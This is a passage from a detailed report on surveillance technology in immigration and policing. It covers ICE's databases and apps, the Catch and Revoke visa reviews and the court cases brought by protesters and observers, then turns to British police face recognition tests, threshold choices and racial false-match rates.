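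DHS reasoned that the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data". That fairly describes the language models that process the criminal records, but it leaves out the features officers described in court: the map, the filters and the option to draw a shape around a neighbourhood. Feng and Stanley (2026), in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, write for the American Civil Liberties Union that DHS's entry seems to understate what the product does.

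An address can also be decisive without proving anything. It determines which car park a team waits in, and so which residents it meets.

In January 2026 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, defended officers in Minneapolis who had demanded that bystanders prove their citizenship. "In every situation we are doing targeted enforcement," she said, adding that officers might question people near a target and have them confirm who they were. Elie Honig, a former federal prosecutor, replied that officers need reasonable suspicion about the individual, and that being near an operation is not enough. By Noem's reasoning, one valid target would justify checks on everyone nearby, so the more loosely officers choose where to operate, the more people they could check.

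DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact. In January, eight months after officers began using it, the department's inventory still listed its testing, impact assessment, fail-safe and appeal process as "in-progress". Agencies had until 3 April to meet the requirements for high-impact tools or stop using them. The department's next inventory, published in July, filled in most of the missing sections. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told FedScoop that the public should ask how the department had handled such tools in the months after the deadline.

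ICE relabelled its licence plate software as a pilot, though the department says it has operated since September 2025. ICE also deleted the section on the software's safeguards. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum requirements. At the September hearing in Oregon, an officer testified that agents had used licence plate readers, though not necessarily this tool, to identify the people detained in two of the disputed arrests.

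## Protesters and foreign students as targets in the United States

US agencies enforce immigration law against people without legal status, but since early 2025 they have also opened files on people because of what they said or where they stood during a protest. Two of these efforts have reached federal courts. One singled out foreign students and academics who criticised Israel's war in Gaza, and the other recorded residents of Maine who had watched or filmed ICE arrests. Both cases depend on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech and peaceful protest.

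### The review of student visas

Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) revealed the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" plan in March 2025. Senior officials said the plan would cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, or other organisations that the United States lists as terrorist. AI would help officials review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials were also reviewing news reports of demonstrations, according to Dawn's *Rights advocates concerned by reported US plan to use AI*.

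The software's search criteria are less clear. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted reports of searches for "pro-Hamas" sentiment, "antisemitic activity" and conduct that merely showed hostility, but pointed out that the programme's full scope was unknown. Those criteria would pick out different people. A post mourning civilians in Gaza, for example, might meet one but not the others.

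The law firm Jackson Lewis described the tools as flagging people for further investigation, which leaves the decision to an official. About 300 people had lost their visas under the programme by April 2025, according to the firm's *‘Catch and Revoke’ Program Takes Off*. The firm did not say how many of them the software had found.

Consular officers applied a similar test to new applicants. A directive of 25 March 2025 required them to review applicants' social media for signs of sympathy with terrorist organisations, and it mentioned students who took part in "pro-Hamas events". Officers could refuse a visa on these grounds, or begin revoking one if the information emerged later. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that in May the administration paused new student visa interviews while it considered wider checks on social media.

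### Names from a private blacklist

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025, after immigration officers arrested Mahmoud Khalil and other campus activists. The case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, went to trial in July. Fifteen witnesses testified over nine days, according to the AAUP, and they described much less use of AI than officials had publicly claimed.

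Peter Hatch, a senior official at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's criminal investigation arm, testified that "most" of the names his team had to investigate came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run, pro-Israel website that publishes profiles of students and academics. HSI moved analysts off counterterrorism, cybercrime and global trade cases to handle the work, according to NewsNation's *Judge finds Trump policy targeting pro-Palestinian campus activists unlawful*.

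Good Morning America (2025) reported that the government looked into more than 5,000 people named on the site. Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case* reports that about ten analysts, known as the "tiger team", wrote more than 100 reports on protesters, and that HSI referred dozens of cases to the State Department. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then personally signed the memos revoking each student's legal status, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules Trump Unlawfully Targeted Noncitizens Over Pro-Palestinian Speech*.

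So only about one name in fifty led to a report. The analysts discarded far more names than the officials in southern Xinjiang did, and in that sense their review was real. But they could choose only among people Canary Mission had already selected, so the site in effect served as a government watchlist that no official had compiled. A student who held the same opinions but had no profile on the site was much less likely to come to the analysts' attention, and a student with a profile could not make the anonymous publisher explain or correct it.

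The analysts' superiors told them to look for "support for terrorist organizations" without giving a clear standard, according to Working Immigrants' *DHS used private sources to identify foreign students* (2025). Internal documents showed that officials could not justify the revocations under anti-terrorism provisions, so they relied on a rarely used part of immigration law that lets the secretary of state act against a noncitizen whose presence would harm US foreign policy. If the aim was to find people whom the law treats as supporters of terrorism, these cases were false positives, and the officials handling them knew that the anti-terrorism grounds were missing.

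The trial did not show that AI picked any of these students, but it did not rule out a separate AI review at the State Department. HSI made dozens of referrals, while roughly 300 visas had been revoked by April, so most of the revocations must have started another way, possibly with software, police reports or tips. The total may also include visas revoked for reasons unrelated to protest.

### The ruling for the academics

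Justice Department lawyers denied having a policy of deporting people for their views. One of them, William Kanellis, called the alleged policy "a product of the imagination and creative conjuring" of the plaintiffs. Rubio had offered a different defence in March 2025, in remarks carried by the Washington Examiner. He argued that a visa is permission to visit. If applicants had said they were coming to stir up antisemitic activity and shut down universities, he said, "we would deny your visa", and the government should be able to remove them for the same conduct later.

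Rubio's argument is strong at the border, where governments have wide discretion over whom to admit, but Khalil and others already lived in the country lawfully. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Deportation Ruling* (2025), issued on 30 September, held that such people have the same free speech rights as citizens. Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, found that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had acted intentionally to chill the speech of the associations' noncitizen members. The Intercept (2025) reported that he also criticised the government's heavy reliance on Canary Mission. The White House called the ruling "outrageous".

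According to Young's findings, officials did not need to catch every protester, or even the worst ones, since a few well-publicised arrests would frighten the others. A low error rate would not have fixed a programme meant to frighten people, because it mainly affected those who were never arrested.

Young chose a remedy narrower than his ruling, declining in January 2026 to issue a broad injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* (2026). He planned to protect the noncitizen members of the two associations from changes to their immigration status, except in certain defined circumstances, the ABA Journal reported. The final order that followed declared the policy unlawful, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers helped bring the case, welcomed that declaration. Foreign students who belong to neither association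 benefit from the declaration but do not receive the protection against status changes.

### A licence plate in Portland, Maine

On 20 January 2026, ICE sent special teams to Maine for "Operation Catch of the Day". DHS announced that it had a list of 1,400 people to arrest. Residents began following and filming the agents. The appeals court that covers Maine has long held that the First Amendment protects filming officers in public, unless the filming interferes with their work.

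Elinor Hilton filmed an arrest in a Home Depot car park on 21 January. Agents recorded her face, told her she would be on "a domestic terrorist watchlist" and said they would come to her house. Two days later Colleen Fagan, a social worker, asked an agent why he was taking down her details. He answered, "Cause we have a nice little database," and added that she was now considered a domestic terrorist.

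Xenia Pantos stopped for a few minutes on the way to work, in a car belonging to their spouse, Carly Williams. Pantos stood at least ten feet from the agents and did not speak to them. Hours later, a man who said he was from DHS called Williams and told her that people doing "that type of thing" were going on a domestic terrorist watchlist. In March, the couple drove to Quebec in Pantos's own car. On the way back, a border officer took their phones and keys for about an hour and asked Williams to describe her car and recite its number plate. The couple gave this account in NPR's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026), and DHS declined to comment on it.

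Court filings have since supplied much of the explanation. According to Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), the agent who made the call, J.C., also put Williams into a category in an investigative database. The public version of the motion blacks out the category but describes the records as being in Investigative Case Management (ICM), the ICE system that Palantir runs, and in TECS, which border officers check when travellers arrive. J.C. tried and failed to create a similar record for Hilton but succeeded with other observers, giving as a reason that they were "professional protestors".

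| Step | What happened to Williams | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Agents noted the car at the scene | People, probably with phones |
| Data linkage | The number plate led to her as the owner | Apparently a search of vehicle records |
| Inference | She went into a category in ICM | Agent J.C. |
| Action | Officers held and questioned her at the border | A border officer, apparently reading an alert |

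Williams had not been at the scene. The agents in Woodburn, Oregon, had made the same mistake when they took a van's driver for its registered owner, which led to a wrongful arrest that a judge could examine. In Maine the record stayed on file, and Williams learned of it by accident when an officer asked about the wrong car.

### Storage, search and AI

ICM is mainly a case file, but agents can also use it to search records from the FBI, the drug and firearms agencies, and SEVIS, the database of foreign students. A search can return a person's relatives, jobs, schooling and phone records. Training documents encourage agents to upload material from the field. A funding document says US citizens are in the system because they too can be prosecuted. Feng and Stanley collected these details.

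No public evidence in the Maine case shows that AI judged an observer to be dangerous. J.C. made that judgement, and the software stored it and showed it two months later to an officer who had never met Williams. A conventional database can do this. The result was more serious than many AI errors, because a trained model that produced such a label could at least have been tested on other people.

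AI may still have helped identify observers. When the case began, the plaintiffs did not know whether agents had run their faces through Mobile Fortify or their license plates through Mobile Companion, an app that ICE adopted in November 2025. Mobile Companion shows where cameras have recorded a vehicle and draws on commercial data about its owner's associates, social media and voter registration. An agent can also put a plate on a watchlist and get an alert whenever a camera in a national network detects it. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

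The evidence is firmer outside Maine. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in June 2026 that DHS had used face recognition on people gathered outside Delaney Hall, a detention centre in New Jersey where protests had led to clashes and dozens of arrests. ICE also has a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to summarise, translate and sort incoming tips. This tool could be the first to categorise a neighbour's report of a "professional protestor", though there is no evidence that this has happened.

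### What ICE denies

Officials have repeatedly denied keeping a database of protesters, and the denials may well be accurate as worded. In a letter of 21 April 2026, Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, told members of Congress that ICE had no database of citizens protesting against it and that DHS had no "separate, standalone database" of people whom officers had encountered but not arrested. He also wrote that any information officers collect about such people is "treated as an official government record". Entering observers into ICM, ICE's case management system, would not contradict the letter.

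The letter also sets out a rule for who can become a target. ICE collects details of people it reasonably believes to be "involved in, or directly supporting, potential violations of federal law", and of people who raise concerns about officers' safety. ICE (2026) gave Senator Ed Markey much the same account. Read narrowly, the rule describes ordinary policing. Some protesters have assaulted officers, and an agency can hardly investigate suspects without keeping notes on them before arresting them.

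The difficulty is who decides what counts as a potential violation. Noem said in July 2025 that videotaping agents on operations was violence. Scarlet Kim, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told NPR that senior officials, including Lyons, had treated filming officers and sharing the footage as possible crimes. An agent who accepts that view can list a woman filming with her phone as a safety concern and believe he is following the rule.

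A separate DHS policy forbids keeping records of how citizens exercise their First Amendment rights, except when the records are pertinent to authorised law enforcement. That exception depends on the same judgement. Mother Jones (2026) found that the department sent the policy to agents only hours before filing it in court.

Other reports point to a wider practice. According to CNN, a DHS official told some agents in Minneapolis in January to collect protesters' licence plates, identification and images. Several observers have said they lost Global Entry, a programme that speeds trusted travellers through the border, after encounters with agents. *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that in July a second group of observers sued over secret files, this time under federal privacy law. Markey and Frost, who have pressed ICE for answers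 in Congress, also noted that the president's "border czar" had said he was pushing for a database of people arrested at protests.

### Hilton v. Mullin

The Maine plaintiffs sued in February 2026. They argue that collecting and keeping people's details because they acted as observers is unlawful retaliation, and that it discourages protected speech without a compelling reason. They make the same two claims about the agents' threats. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) sets out all four counts.

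The government answered that the agents had made "empty threats" that violated department policy, and that neither Hilton nor Fagan, then the only named plaintiffs, was in any database. On 23 March the court refused an emergency order. It found no evidence yet of a database or an informal policy, though it noted that the government had been careful not to deny that a database existed. It also thought the proposed order was too vague, because officers may lawfully collect data on someone who obstructs an arrest, and an order against "retaliation" would not make clear what they could still collect.

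After the two sides exchanged evidence, the plaintiffs, now including Pantos and Williams, asked for an injunction on 2 October. They say the evidence disproves the claim that only a few rogue agents were responsible. When one team reported that it was leading observers to the observers' own homes, the command centre replied "Take em home". A witness speaking for the department testified that agents may do this, and that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique. The plaintiffs want the court to order Williams's records archived and to forbid the home visits and the watchlist threats.

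This is one side's reading, and much of the evidence is under seal. It covers agents from only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine. The Portland Press Herald asked the court on 23 October to unseal the files, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026). Protect Democracy's case page listed no ruling on the injunction by late November. The plaintiffs' strongest point is that the government told the court in March that the threats were empty, although J.C. had carried one of them out.

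### The memorandum on domestic terrorism

The government had given the agents' phrase "domestic terrorist" a much broader meaning than its legal one. Federal law defines domestic terrorism as criminal acts dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate the population or coerce the government. On 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, or NSPM-7. It directs the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which the FBI works with other agencies and local police, to investigate and disrupt political violence and intimidation.

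As a rule for choosing targets, NSPM-7 is broader than the legal definition in two ways. Trump ordered that terrorism priorities include trespass, civil disorder and organised doxing (publishing someone's personal details), alongside assault and threats. He also named beliefs that he said were common among those behind the violence, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and extremism on migration, race and gender.

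Investigators have always considered motive, and the memorandum does not make any belief a crime. But a belief is a very poor predictor of violence. Even if every attacker were hostile to capitalism, almost everyone who shared that view would be innocent, as with the home language in the first section's example.

Attorney General Pam Bondi issued instructions for carrying out the memorandum in December 2025. Her memo listed doxing of officers as domestic terrorism, according to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026), and she told the FBI to compile a list of groups that might be involved in such acts. DHS officials had already described posting videos of agents as doxing. An official who combined these positions could treat filming an arrest as domestic terrorism, and the agents in Portland made the same connection aloud a month later.

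It is much harder to establish how often investigators have used the memorandum against individuals. In January 2026 the journalist Ken Klippenstein, citing two senior national security officials, reported that DHS and the FBI kept secret watchlists of anti-ICE and pro-Palestinian protesters under code names such as "Grapevine" and "Sparta". NPR has not confirmed this. Lyons responded that ICE did not maintain, add to or access information from the programmes, but he did not speak for the FBI or the rest of DHS.

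### People who stop speaking

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech because they expect the government to watch or punish them. Williams and Pantos say they have stopped observing ICE, and Hilton and Fagan say they do less of it or take precautions. Their accounts are sworn, but all four have a stake in the case. Researchers have tried to measure the effect more generally.

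The studies closest to the Maine case rely on interviews. For a 2023 article in Big Data & Society, Amy Stevens, Pete Fussey and colleagues interviewed people whom the Zimbabwean state had put under surveillance. The interviewees described lasting fear and distrust of friends and colleagues, and said human rights defenders had become less able to organise. Interviews like these can show how the harm works and how it spreads to people around the target, but not how common it is. Zimbabwe's activists also face dangers that most Americans don't.

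Surveys reach more people but ask about imagined situations. For a 2017 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney surveyed more than 1,200 American internet users about such situations. About six in ten said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online if they knew the government was monitoring them. People may not act as they predict, and the question itself may suggest the answer.

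Penney's 2016 study avoided that problem by using records of behaviour. It compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance. Traffic fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the measure. Something else in the news could explain part of the drop, and a drop in reading about terrorism doesn't show that people also avoided protests.

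Experiments are the best way to test whether surveillance makes people less willing to speak. In a 2016 study, Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, showed 255 people a made-up Facebook post about US air strikes and reminded some of them, chosen at random, that the government might be monitoring what they did online. The reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. The sample was small, and Stoycheff measured only willingness to comment on one post.

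All this supports the claim that some people fall silent when they feel watched, but it doesn't show how many people in Maine did. In March the judge there noted that a plaintiff's own apprehension is not enough for an emergency order and that the threat of repeated injury must be real and immediate. At that point Hilton and Fagan had submitted no evidence of times they had stayed at home. By October the plaintiffs could add the hour at the Canadian border and an incident in June, when an agent led Hilton to the address on her driving licence and stopped in front of the house.

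## British police face searches, their thresholds and their racial error rates

ICE has published no field error rate for its face recognition app, Mobile Fortify. The British government has commissioned tests of similar software that British police use, and has published the results by ethnicity, sex and age. At some settings, the program behind the national police database made far more false matches for black and Asian people than for white people. The gap depended on the match threshold, which police chiefs could change.

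### Searching old photographs and watching crowds

Many British face searches take place after a crime. An officer has a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, a doorbell or social media, and software compares it with photographs of people police have detained. The Police National Database holds about 19 million of these custody images. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, buys the software, and its *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports around 25,000 searches of the images a month.

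Live facial recognition uses cameras on police vans or lamp posts to film people walking past in public places, and software compares each face with a watchlist. If the software finds a likely match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. Otherwise it deletes the face data at once. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's research office.

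### How software scores a face

The program finds the face in the picture and locates the eyes. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers. The network has learned to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. The program compares this template with the template of every photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.

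One common measure treats each template as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Suppose a template had only two numbers, and the crime-scene picture produced (3, 4). A custody photograph with the template (4, 3) would score (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while one with (4, −3) would score 0. Real templates have hundreds of numbers. Manufacturers use different scales, so a score of 0.8 from one program doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another.

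Finally, the program ranks the photographs and returns those that score above the threshold. Without a threshold, a search always produces candidates, and if the person isn't in the database, all of them are wrong. The false positive identification rate is how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match.

### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the database's program, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The government published the results in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies*.

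The laboratory had photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies that supply actors and extras. The photographs included police-style portraits, phone and ordinary camera pictures, and selfies. The laboratory compared them with about 180,000 real custody photographs, around 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups: white, black and Asian (in British usage, mostly South Asian). It ran 3,513 searches for people whose portrait was in the collection and 3,914 for people whose portrait was not.

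With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The other searches went much worse at low thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positive identification rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
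| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false match rate for black people combines very different rates for men and women. People under 42 also had more false matches than older people. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the program missed more people. It found 87% of black people, 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people.

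The figures for small groups are uncertain. Only 60 volunteers were black women, and the standard error on their rate at the 0.80 threshold is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate for pictures like these could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. The white rate of 0.04% probably comes from a single volunteer, since its standard error is as large as the rate. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the gap between white people and the other two groups. Differences in offending cannot explain it either, because every search behind these rates was for someone not in the collection.

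### What the rates mean for one search

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a black woman whom police have never detained has about a one in ten chance of returning a false match. For a white person whom police have never detained, the chance is one in 2,500.

Any harm from a wrong match falls on the person in the custody photograph, since the woman in the crime-scene picture remains unidentified. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person being searched for, so errors in searches for black women mainly affect other black women with custody photographs.

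An officer's trust in a match should also depend on the share of searches that are for people in the database, which works like the base rate in the first section's example. The figures below use the laboratory's rates at a threshold of 0.80 and 1,000 searches for each group.

| | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| If half are in the database: right matches | 497 | 493 |
| Searches with only wrong matches | 50 | fewer than 1 |
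| Share of matches that are right | 91% | over 99% |
| If one in ten is in the database: right matches | 99 | 99 |
| Searches with only wrong matches | 89 | 1 |
| Share of matches that are right | 53% | 99% |

Two officers can get the same result above the same threshold, but one officer's match may be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

The real database is about 100 times as large as the test collection, so false matches at a given threshold are probably more common than in the test. But the gap in false match rates between racial groups may be narrower, because the database presumably holds many more white faces than black ones, and so more lookalikes for white people.

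The laboratory also estimated how wrong top matches would be distributed if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them, with the threshold at 0.70. Black women make up 1% of arrests in the three ethnic groups but would account for 9% of the wrong top matches. Asian men make up 7% of arrests and would account for 27%, while White men make up 69% and would account for 29%.

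### The threshold that police forces had reversed

Police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reported that the chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

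Council documents acknowledged that the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex, but said that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit". The forces had reason to want more matches, because a search that returns nobody can leave a rape or a robbery unsolved, while a wrong name may take up only a few minutes of an officer's time if a check rules it out.

But the forces lost three quarters of their results, whereas the laboratory's program lost only about 7% of its correct matches when the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90. Either most of the lost results were false, or pictures from real investigations score so much lower than the test photographs that a high threshold removes correct matches too. Police could have found out which by following up a sample. Neither the NPCC nor the Home Office has published such a check, and both refused to tell Wilding and Boffey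 which threshold is now in force.

The Home Office reported that, at the setting police use, the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the program reaches that rate only at settings of about 0.80 or below, where the racial gaps are large. This suggests that police use a setting in that range.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that the Home Office and police had not told it about the bias earlier, despite regular contact. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

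### The replacement algorithm and poor pictures

The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", reissued training and guidance, and asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) supports the claim about bias for thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on the algorithm's own scale. At any threshold in that range, the Idemia algorithm found everyone it should have and made no false matches on the same volunteers and custody photographs.

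Outside that range the program does make errors, but the racial gaps in false matches are smaller. When the threshold was low enough to produce false matches in 5% of searches, the laboratory found a significant difference only by age. With a very high threshold, the program missed black women more often than black men. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, an article in Biometric Update, reports that Cognitec said later versions of its program were more accurate and much less biased. Both replies suggest that large racial gaps are avoidable, at least on good photographs.

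The test photographs were good, with the volunteers' eyes about 200 pixels apart after cropping. Security cameras often capture far less detail. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026), of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, examined how much that matters. Geradts generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and rendered each as a passport photograph, as security camera stills with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and as video. Eight face recognition programs then compared the pictures, with the threshold for each kind of picture set so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people produced a false match.

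Error rates hardly differed between ethnic groups on passport photographs. On camera stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches, and European faces had almost none. A commercial program that forensic laboratories use failed to match 17% of same-person pairs on stills and 44% on video. The newest programs were more accurate but no fairer across ethnic groups.

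Artificial faces can exaggerate such effects, because the generator may make some groups look too much alike. The differences were roughly half as large with a second generator. Tests on photographs of real people found differences in the same direction, though their size varied. Neither these results nor a perfect score on sharp portraits shows whether Idemia's program is biased on security footage.

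The difference could also affect trials. Forensic experts sometimes express a face match as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the score is if both pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts found that a ratio calibrated on a mixed population will overstate the evidence against people from some groups and understate it against Europeans. The difference between the extremes was about fivefold.

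The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports that the National Physical Laboratory tested the program in 2026 and found no significant group differences at two of the three thresholds it considered for police use. Essex Police had by then paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

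### Officers who check the match

The Home Office's main defence is human review. A trained operator compares the pictures, an investigating officer then reviews the match and looks for other evidence, and nobody may treat the search result as proof. How well this works depends on how often these reviewers notice that two similar faces belong to different people.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, gave 801 untrained volunteers pairs of good-quality portraits that one of four commercial programs had scored as similar. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work. In a loose threshold range, the volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. In the strictest range they accepted 21%, because the false matches that get past a strict threshold look more alike. They also rejected about a third of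 the true matches.

Reviewers are worse at spotting the false matches that pass a higher threshold, but they see far fewer of them, so their higher error rate isn't a reason for police to lower thresholds. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers like these would accept nearly 90. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 produces ten, of which they would accept about two.

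British operators are trained and should do better than these volunteers, but they often work with worse pictures. They also know that the program has suggested a match, which Edakoth and colleagues hid from their volunteers. A second review by the investigating officer may help less than it seems, because the officer knows that a trained colleague has already confirmed the match.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the NPCC documents. Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury on 8 January 2026 for a burglary 100 miles from where he had been at the time, according to *Automated facial recognition software*, an account from his barrister's chambers, Doughty Street. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers took him into custody.

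Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reported that police had Choudhury's photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They had released him without further action. The force later wrote that the 2026 arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reported that the force denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had assessed the images themselves. That assessment had not prevented the arrest. Choudhury is suing for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law.

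### Photo line-ups after a face search

Police may try to confirm a match by asking a witness to pick the culprit from a line-up of photographs. This doesn't independently confirm the match, because the search chose the suspect for resembling the culprit. If the suspect is innocent, the witness has to tell the culprit apart from one of the closest lookalikes in a huge database.

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested this with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame in the United States. The students learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of other men. They then viewed six photographs one at a time and decided whether any showed him. Some line-ups replaced him with the most similar face a program found among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs.

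Students wrongly picked the lookalike in 8% of line-ups when it came from the smallest collection, 9% with the middle one and 20% with the largest. They were somewhat more confident in their choices with the largest collection than with the middle one. The students were not crime witnesses, and all the photographs showed African American men, so the rates may not apply to real cases. But the largest collection was far smaller than the British database, and a bigger database would tend to contain closer lookalikes.

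Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in the United States that involved both a face search and a mistaken witness. One is the Detroit arrest of Robert Williams, in which an examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidates from a search of 49 million photographs. In another, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, although the victim's description did not mention a pregnancy. Indiana now forbids police to hold a line-up after a face match unless they have other evidence against the suspect. The rule directly addresses the circularity by requiring a reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on the suspect's face.

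### Live cameras in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) is the main source of published figures on live facial recognition cameras. Its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 covers about 3.1 million faces. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that live camera deployments led to 962 arrests, and that over a quarter of these were of people involved in violence against women and girls.

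The force counted ten false alerts, or about one for every 310,000 faces. Officers dismissed four without stopping anyone and approached the people flagged by the other six, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. None of the ten alerts led to an arrest. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false, a far better record than that of any other system in this report so far.

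Eight of the ten people were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, although the AI Incident Database's report has "black or ethnic minorities". Ten is a small sample, but even if half of all passers-by had been black, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance only about 5% of the time. The cause could be the software or the watchlist, since a list with more black faces would give black passers-by more lookalikes. An earlier laboratory test of the Met's system found a significant imbalance against black people at two low thresholds, 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

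The force's count also depends on what it calls a false alert. In April 2026, Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* described a roofer whom police wrongly arrested at a live camera deployment, held for 24 hours and took to court. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology. GB News' *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'* reported the wrongful arrest of a Mr McMahon, 59, who may be the same man. The Met's response to GB News concerned searches of stored photographs, not live cameras.

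Both accounts would make sense if an earlier search had wrongly identified the man as a suspect and police had then put his own face on the watchlist. The camera would have recognised him correctly, and the force could have counted the alert as a success although he was innocent.

Results also vary by location. During a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met plans to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Their false match rate was lower than the Met's.

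### Who may go on a watchlist

The Met writes its own rules for live cameras, in a policy dated 11 September 2024. The High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) sets out how it works. A watchlist may contain only specified "Sought Persons", and its purpose is to find people who are wanted or missing and to protect the public. Police may use the cameras in three situations:

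- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect major events and critical infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggests that a sought person is likely to be at a certain place

Senior officers must authorise each use, after weighing whether it is proportionate, including whether it might discourage lawful protest.

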